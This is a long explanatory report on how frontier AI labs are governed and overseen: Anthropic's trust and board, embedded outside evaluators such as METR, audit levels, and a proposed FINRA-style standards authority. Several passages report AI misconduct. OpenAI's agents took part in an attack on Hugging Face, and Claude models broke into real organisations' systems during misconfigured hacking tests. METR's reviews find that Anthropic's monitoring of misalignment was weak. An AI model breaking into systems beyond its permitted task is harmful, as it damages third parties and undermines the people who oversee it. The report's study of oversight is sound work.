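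The board has since grown to seven, and Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public changes how its seats are filled. The table draws on two accounts. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, is based on the company's certificate of incorporation. *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* (Head Topics), a rewritten news story, describes the October 2026 prospectus.

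| Who fills the seat | Before the share sale | Under the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 (one vacant) | 3 |
| The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee | 0 | 1 |
| Stockholders | 3 | 3 |

Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and loops found his seat still empty in October. The vacancy left three directors on each side, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie. For at least four months, the trustees had the right to a board majority but did not use it.

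Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) correctly states that directors elected through the trust's stock will make up a majority of the board. That majority depends on the seventh director, however, and Head Topics expects the founders to control the committee that must approve that person. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on the nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's formal power therefore allows a founder to help block the trust's choice of director.

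The founders will also hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the three stockholder directors. Each founder gets one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. This protects the company well from outside investors, who could not force a merger or vote out the board, as the prospectus warns them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. But unlike the trustees, the founders aren't disinterested. Each has more than 240 million ordinary shares, although they have promised to give 80 per cent of their wealth to charity.

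It is harder to establish who can change the trust itself. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent, but didn't publish the percentages required. The company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders could also enforce the trust's terms, so enforcement depends partly on the people the trust is meant to restrain. When loops read the certificate three years later, it contained no way to override the trust without the trustees' agreement, so any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. A voting agreement, also private, may limit which directors the trust can choose.

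Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees will receive their own class of stock, with votes on a limited set of matters. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff gained in 2023 by threatening to leave. They might use it to defend the mission when the trust is too weak to do so, or to protect their own equity from a trust that enforces the mission strictly. Mowshowitz expects the trust to have real power only once enough founders have left.

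The trust is known to have used its power only to appoint directors to Anthropic's board. In May 2025 it chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. The trust's chair, Buddy Shah, cited his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society (Advanced Television, *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). The trust's other appointees on the board in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Those two make up the board's safety and risk committee. All three appointees know how to run large organisations, but none made a career in AI safety, which fits Mowshowitz's description of the trust as a body for good governance and not for AI safety.

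Hastings and Jay Kreps were both on the board in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell short. They may have agreed with the company's reasons, and Anthropic has not published how they voted. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told reporters that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. Dropping the promise was at least a small version of that test, and the trust's directors did not prevent it.

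### Earlier and better informed, but under pressure

Defenders of internal control can reply that outsiders usually act too late. A regulator like the FTC investigates after something has gone wrong, and a court may take years. Kolter can sit in when OpenAI's directors discuss a model nobody outside has seen, and can object before customers depend on it. Insiders also have the records. After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. No outsider could have ordered that search so quickly or known where to look.

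Still, the company made that search only after a rival's accident had become public. OpenAI's safety committee already had its full powers in May 2026, but it could not act on early warning signs that the company's engineers had not recognised. An overseer inside a company has access to what the company knows, but that may not be enough.

OpenAI and Anthropic have protected their governance mainly against investors' votes. Investors can't vote out OpenAI's safety committee or outvote Anthropic's founders. Neither arrangement stops employees from leaving together for a rival, a threat that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. A year later, OpenAI's own leadership proposed ending the nonprofit's control, and it took two attorneys general with legal authority over charities to preserve it.

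## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

The directors and trustees who oversee OpenAI and Anthropic learn about the companies' models mostly from company staff. In the autumn of 2026, both companies promised to admit outside evaluators, who would see much of what employees see but work for someone else.

### Who evaluates, and how an engagement runs

Most evaluators are small nonprofits. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive their users or developers, and SecureBio studies whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Commercial firms do similar work for a fee. Faculty has tested models for several leading labs and belongs to Accenture, a consultancy with about 799,000 employees, according to a press release carried by Investing News Network, *Accenture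 and Anthropic Partner to Build Team of Embedded Evaluators at Anthropic*.

An engagement begins with a contract that sets out what the evaluator will examine, what it may see and who approves the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that outsiders rarely see these contracts and that the lab can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The lab then gives access, which for most evaluators has meant only sending a model questions and reading its answers, as a customer would. To test the flaw-finding model from the earlier example, an evaluator might give it programs the lab had not tried and compare its success rate with the lab's figure. The evaluator then sends a draft to the lab, which corrects mistakes and may ask for cuts. Under some contracts, the lab can also block publication.

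A review can change what the lab publishes. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) found in a review that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, and also published an updated review that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. The report relied on evidence that Anthropic kept private, such as a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) noted in the updated review that it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

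### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company and not just its released products. An auditor would look at how a lab uses models internally, protects its computers and makes decisions about safety, all of which mattered in the July incident. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how far the auditor has to take the company's word:

- **Level 1** matches the best practice of 2025. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
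- **Level 2** gives the auditor more non-public information and a view of risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs, and level 1 for the rest.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At level 4 an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has been counted among the first level 1 audits. Anthropic shared drafts of its report on sabotage by its models both with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

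Suppose the lab with the flaw-finding model shows its auditor results from 500 attempted break-ins. At level 1, the auditor could judge whether those results support the lab's conclusion. At level 2, the auditor might also talk to the testers and search the logs for attempts the lab left out. Even then, a lab determined to hide its worst results might succeed, so a favourable audit below level 4 still depends on some honesty from the company.

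Giving evaluators more access doesn't make a poor test reliable. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), warns that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know.

### Private auditors under public oversight

Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing that is "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". Most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with new models. Private auditors would also spread power over AI among more institutions, since governments already hold regulatory and national security powers. Without public oversight, however, private auditing could become a show of compliance. Public authorities would therefore set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, accredit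 them, and penalise negligent or misleading audits. Financial auditing already divides the work this way, but Enron's collapse showed that it can fail badly when auditors depend on a few large clients.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain business from its proposals. Their case against relying on governments may be weaker than it looks, because public institutes in Britain and the United States already test models before release. Governments have yet to put most of their part of the arrangement in place, though California has begun to set standards for verifiers and a bill in Congress would license them nationally.

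Supporters of outside audits disagree about whether to make them compulsory. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues that strong legal requirements can prevent labs from staging tests merely to reassure the public. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology replies that organisations that commission an assessment only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. If both are right, a legal duty would raise standards at the least willing labs but do little for the rest.

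### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow the improvement of their models in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first step of his plan was to place independent evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators similar access. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

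Embedded evaluators work inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee. They can follow a model through training, watch managers decide whether to release it, and question the people involved. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants the public to be able to hold it to account but can't publish information that would help criminals or competitors. It therefore plans to show that information to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

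#### Accenture and the question of money

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, with its Faculty business set to lead the work. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity in this area. Accenture's press release describes the investment more broadly as being in AI safety. The figure is each company's planned spending, not the price of a contract between them. Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, but says that in the long term the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments.

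On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what would make an embedded evaluator independent. The letter said that no frontier lab should own or govern the evaluator, that it should have no other significant business with the labs, and that nobody should pay it according to what it finds. Accenture appears not to meet the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic described the group's first product as a way to help companies put Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at the centre of their software development. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, their colleagues would have to explain the fault to customers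 they were trying to sell Claude to.

METR accepts donations but no payment for its evaluations, although the labs give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Its budget is small compared with Accenture's plans. Its largest announced gift was about $17 million in 2024, through a philanthropic programme, the Audacious Project. METR also says it takes no money from AI companies' executives. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's funding rule only partly addresses their concern, since it doesn't cover investors, friendships or former jobs.

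#### METR's terms

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started working inside the company, with desks, company laptops and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists the exceptions to this access, which include customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers and the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak, since evaluators may also work for its rivals, but it expects to share details when an assessment requires them. The six work separately from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

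CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* confirms that METR can publish without Anthropic's prior approval and that Anthropic can make only limited redactions. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR has the highest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators on the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. On the lowest tier, SecureBio and others carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them. Readers therefore need to know the tier of an evaluator that has tested a model, because a lowest-tier evaluator may have published nothing only because Anthropic withheld permission.

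Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Examiners have a legal right to be there and represent an agency that can penalise the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Two other METR teams reported on Anthropic that autumn, under earlier agreements. One reviewed the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. The other spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The table compares their terms with those of the embedded team.

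| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of risks from misalignment, published 20 October | The internal version of the August risk report | Veto it or redact any part; it redacted nothing |
| Study of research speed, published 5 November | Data on training, computing power and unreleased models, plus staff interviews | Redact any non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most useful |
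| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, with set exceptions | Redact only material in narrow categories agreed in advance |

The October review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic allowed these criticisms to be published, and METR changed only some wording and details of method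 in response to Anthropic's comments.

The other team had far more evidence. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. This matters for safety because a lab whose models help build their successors could produce models with dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

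Some of METR's evidence came from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Including them, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of test results, compared with Anthropic's published figure of 1.7. The gap is small given the uncertainty, but Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the underlying pace had not changed. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

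METR used the same data to check Anthropic's August report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had set that threshold itself and updated it in the same *Risk Report* (2026). Five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

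Readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. For example, METR had little confidence in its finding that no bottleneck was likely to stop progress over the next year, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), a German repost on uncutnews.ch, records that METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

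Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that explaining what drove the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and worsen the risk that worried METR. That is a good reason not to publish the details, but not a reason to show them only to METR. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full text of an audit to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

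Redactions needn't be so heavy. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for the risk that AI agents inside the labs might act without permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where marked in the text. It is unclear whether the narrower categories agreed for the embedded team would have protected the evidence that Anthropic cut in November.

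At no point could METR have forced Anthropic to publish that evidence, hand over a document or slow its research.

### Incidents and the dismissals at OpenAI

METR investigates accidents as well as models. It generally reads the transcripts, interviews employees and studies the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. With Redwood Research, it examined how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the Hugging Face attack. However, OpenAI had agreed to only a short list of questions about the agents, which did not include why its engineers failed to understand the unauthorised traffic they saw in May.

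METR then turned to the cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into real systems. Preparing for this review helped Anthropic find the fourth case, from January. While collecting material for METR in August, Anthropic's staff discovered that their first search, run partly with AI, had missed the transcripts containing that case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else of similar severity. An outsider might still want to check a sample, since a Claude model was judging the conduct of other Claude models.

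Outside testing also brings risks. All four break-ins happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models they were in a closed simulation, but they were connected to the internet because someone had set up the test environment wrongly. The models were running without their usual safeguards, as is normal in such tests. As labs admit more evaluators, more organisations will be handling models without those safeguards.

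An evaluator also depends on what a lab's staff are willing to tell it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, and a spokesperson said they had broken company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and feared the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account, saying that working closely with independent safety organisations was a core part of its safety effort and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

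The two accounts may overlap, since an employee who gave an evaluator information without permission could have broken the policy while trying to make the evaluation honest. Outsiders can't tell without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, discusses the dismissals alongside David Robinson's resignation the same week. Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and thought the labs were not being careful enough. His departure adds to doubts about OpenAI's culture but is not evidence about these three cases. Anthropic made this kind of dispute less likely by encouraging its staff to talk to METR's embedded team as they would to a colleague who works on misalignment.

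### What an experiment with pollution auditors suggests

Bauer-Kahan has heard evaluators say that they must be careful, because they want the labs to let them back in. The best evidence on how much such pressure distorts an audit comes from factories in western India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the state of Gujarat. Certain polluting plants there had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom each plant chose and paid itself. The economists studied 473 plants and left about half of them under this system. For the others, chosen at random, they made several changes together:

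1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. For particulates, such as soot and dust, they reported only 7 per cent of plants above the limit, but the true share, based on repeat measurements, was 59 per cent. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most. The economists changed several things at once, so it is hard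 to know how much each contributed.

Central payment would be the easiest of these changes to copy in AI. Anthropic has endorsed it as a long-term aim, and Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to contribute to a common fund. She compares direct payment to the market for bond ratings before 2008, when sellers could in effect choose whichever agency gave them the rating they wanted. But METR already takes no fees from the labs and still depends on them for access. The Gujarat plants had to be audited, so a pooled fund for AI evaluators would probably achieve much less without a legal right of entry.

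Random assignment works best with many plants and many auditors. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and few evaluators are able to examine them closely, so an evaluator could expect to return to the same lab before long and would still have reason to stay on good terms with it. An evaluator may also need weeks to learn how a lab works, and rotation would waste that knowledge and spread secrets between competitors. An independent body could at least choose the evaluator, even from a short list. Some researchers also want labs to admit several evaluators at once, which would make it harder for one to go easy on the company unnoticed.

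A second evaluator could repeat part of the work, such as rerunning a hacking test or searching the same transcripts. But the engineers in Gujarat could compare their readings with a legal limit, and nothing similar exists for judging how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. METR's researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the same data on research speed, so two honest evaluators could easily disagree. A body that rewarded evaluators for agreeing might lead them to copy each other.

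The Gujarat regulator could also order a plant to close or have its utilities cut off, which gave the worst polluters a reason to reduce their pollution once auditors reported honestly. A lab that receives a bad review from METR may lose customers or face questions from the FTC, but it can keep running the model.

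## An industry standards authority on the model of Wall Street's FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees stockbrokers in the United States, can put a firm out of business, which METR can't do. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, funded by the industry, that writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Two months later Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own version, without a public agency overseeing it.

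### Where FINRA's power comes from

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. It is a nonprofit corporation whose staff aren't government employees, but nearly all its power over those firms comes from a statute, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Congress amended the Act in 1938 to provide for associations of this kind.

The Securities Exchange Act requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to ordinary brokers. Members' fees pay most of its costs. To adopt a new rule, FINRA files a draft with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to approve or reject the draft but can extend this to about eight months. Some changes, including most changes to fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also delete or rewrite any FINRA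 rule on its own initiative.

Suppose FINRA's examiners suspect that a broker has charged customers fees it never disclosed:

1. They demand records and testimony. FINRA can't issue subpoenas, but it can suspend or bar a member that refuses.
2. FINRA's enforcement staff file a complaint. A panel hears it, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry.
3. If the panel finds against the broker, it can impose a fine, a suspension or expulsion.
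4. The broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court.

FINRA's authority depends on compulsory membership. In 2011 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that FINRA can't sue a broker to collect a fine. Brokers pay because FINRA can expel them, and an expelled broker can't trade. If the law let brokers work without joining, a broker could avoid a fine by resigning and keep working.

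### Hassabis's proposal and the Treasury's

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July 2026. He wanted a US government-backed body to test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before a lab could deploy it in the United States. According to TechCentral, independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The rules would cover frontier models from any country but exempt start-ups and academic systems.

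He expected most of the money to come from industry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him arguing that the body would need this money to attract top technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. Elon Musk and the chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI praised the plan. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation.

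Under this plan, the lab with the flaw-finding model would give it to the body about a month before launch. The body's testers would measure how often the model broke into programs, using the same method they applied to rival models. The lab could ignore a bad result during the voluntary phase, but not in the later phase. However, a private body cannot bar a model from the American market by itself. That would require an act of Congress or an existing federal power broad enough to cover it.

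Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The report, reprinted as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), describes an independent body that would report to the SEC and give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks were worried about AI-assisted hacking, and the labs were frustrated with the government, which in June had used export controls to make Anthropic take its newest models offline.

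The plan did not specify which tests the body would run, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. The SEC specializes in securities and company disclosures to investors, so it would have had to hire people who could judge a decision about a model's hacking ability. Bessent's plan also had opponents within Trump's circle. David Sacks, who still advised the president, blamed the push for government approval of models for helping Chinese developers catch up.

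Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the White House drafted an executive order to create a federally overseen body, but that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration.

### The labs' own plan

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not said how it would enforce any of this. By early December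 there was no public sign that it had launched.

If the authority launches, it could give the White House Accord the common standard for auditors that the Accord lacks. It would also be more ambitious than the industry's existing group, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities and publish advice on good practice, but the Forum doesn't approve auditors or decide whether a model has passed a test. TechCentral notes that Musk's xAI was the only major frontier lab outside the Forum.

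| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Standards Authority | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must firms take part? | Yes, by federal law | Not at first; later, to release in the US | No | No |
| Who oversees it? | The SEC | The US government, in a form still to be settled | No public body | No public body |
| Who pays? | Mostly its members | Mostly the industry | Not announced | Its members |
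| Strongest sanction | Expulsion, which ends a firm's business | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not announced | None over a model |
| Outside appeal | The SEC, then federal courts | Not settled | Not announced | None |

Without a statute, the authority would have to rely on contracts and reputation. Members could sign an agreement to submit their models and pay a penalty for breaking the rules. Large customers or insurers might require its certificate, which would make leaving expensive. But a lab that expected its best model to fail could still resign before the test, and Meta or xAI might never join.

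### What competitors may agree on

The authority's members would be direct rivals making rules about one another's products, so antitrust law would apply to most of what they did. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between separate firms, so a lab that decides on its own to delay a model and fix a fault does not violate it. Labs that join an authority and promise to follow its rules have almost certainly made an agreement, and a court would then look at what the rules do.

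Courts reject plain agreements to limit output without considering any justification, but Holland & Knight explain that they judge many other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. A safety motive is a weaker defence than one might expect. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court thought that exempting dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

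Sharing technical warnings is the easiest case under antitrust law. The Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. If one lab's agents escape from a sandbox, the lab could probably tell its rivals about the flaw the agents used. Common test methods are probably safe too, if each lab decides for itself what to do with the results. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, talks about release dates, spending on training and the pace of innovation come much closer to violating antitrust law.

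A shared threshold for release is harder to classify. Members might agree not to release any model that breaks into more than a tenth of a set of test programs until it has passed a further review. Courts usually judge product standards under the rule of reason, but this one would keep some products off the market, and any lab whose model scored 9 per cent would gain from a rival's delay. The Supreme Court decided a similar case in 1988, after makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep a competing plastic product out of its code. The Court ruled against the largest of those makers. It accepted that private safety standards can help competition, provided the procedure stops members with money at stake from biasing the result. An independent board would therefore give the authority some legal protection as well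 as credibility.

In Hassabis's plan, the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). But a joint slowdown, such as an agreement to start no large training runs before March, would be the hardest to defend.

#### The request for a waiver

In September Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" that would let rivals hold certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies didn't need one just to talk about safety. By October, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026), AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

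FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected to companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, which he saw as a way to shut out new competitors. He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express), although he gave this as a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, antitrust enforcers from the Biden administration, also saw no need for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with a specific concern, and the department was considering new guidance.

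Guidance would help, but only Congress can create an exemption. Guidance describes how officials intend to use their own discretion and doesn't stop anyone else from suing. On 18 September, six days after Amodei published the essay calling for a slowdown, subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but still argue that the alleged agreement to slow down is illegal. They may struggle to prove that public statements of support amount to an agreement, but a written rule of the Standards Authority would make an agreement much easier to prove.

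Brokers have had better protection from antitrust law than the AI labs. In 1975 the Supreme Court refused to apply that law to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, which would otherwise have been price-fixing, because the SEC had the power to supervise them and was using it. The labs lost the chance of a similar defence when the plan for federal oversight stalled. A private authority can work quickly without waiting for officials' approval, but that approval might have made its stronger rules lawful.

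### How much public power a private body may hold

Congress could remove the antitrust problem by writing the authority into law and requiring labs to join, as it did with brokers. But the private nondelegation doctrine limits the power Congress can give a private body. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law because private boards only proposed prices and a public commission decided on them. A private body may therefore help to regulate if a public agency keeps control.

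Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, used this doctrine to challenge FINRA in court. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money, ordered it expelled and told it to stop the practices. Alpine appealed within FINRA, which normally delays an expulsion. FINRA then accused Alpine of disobeying the order to stop and began a faster proceeding that could have expelled it before the SEC reviewed the case. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that Alpine would probably win its argument that expulsion without prior SEC review gave a private body too much power. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. FINRA kept the rest of its powers, and the court didn't decide Alpine's separate claim that FINRA's hearing officers hold government office without a proper appointment.

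A second warning comes from horse racing, where Congress created a private authority in 2020 to write safety and anti-doping rules under FTC oversight. A federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled in 2022 that the FTC had too little power over those rules, and Congress quickly gave the agency the power to change them. In 2024 the same court objected to the way the authority enforced the rules. Other appeals courts upheld the scheme, and in 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the 2024 ruling and told the New Orleans court to reconsider.

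An AI authority with legal force would thus need a public agency that could rewrite its rules and, to be safe, review any ban on a model before it took effect. In the flaw-finding case, the authority might finish its tests in 30 days, but the lab could argue that losing the American market is as serious as expulsion and that it should be allowed to keep selling until the agency rules. Congress could shorten the wait by requiring the agency to decide within days. The agency would still need people who understood the tests well enough to disagree with the authority, and the government's shortage of such people is one of the main reasons for having a private body. The labs' planned authority avoids the constitutional problem because it would have no public power.

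### Capture, cost and speed

An authority funded by the labs may come to serve them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* repeats the comparison with bond ratings before 2008, when issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA limits the danger by giving public representatives more board seats than industry, but those representatives' own interests can shift over time. The essay proposes that AI companies fund shared testing tools but not the work of defining "safe".

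The danger is probably greater in AI than on Wall Street because an AI authority would have far fewer members. FINRA has thousands and can expel one with little effect on its income. An AI authority might get a fifth or more of its income from a single lab, so it would find that lab's threat to leave much harder to ignore.

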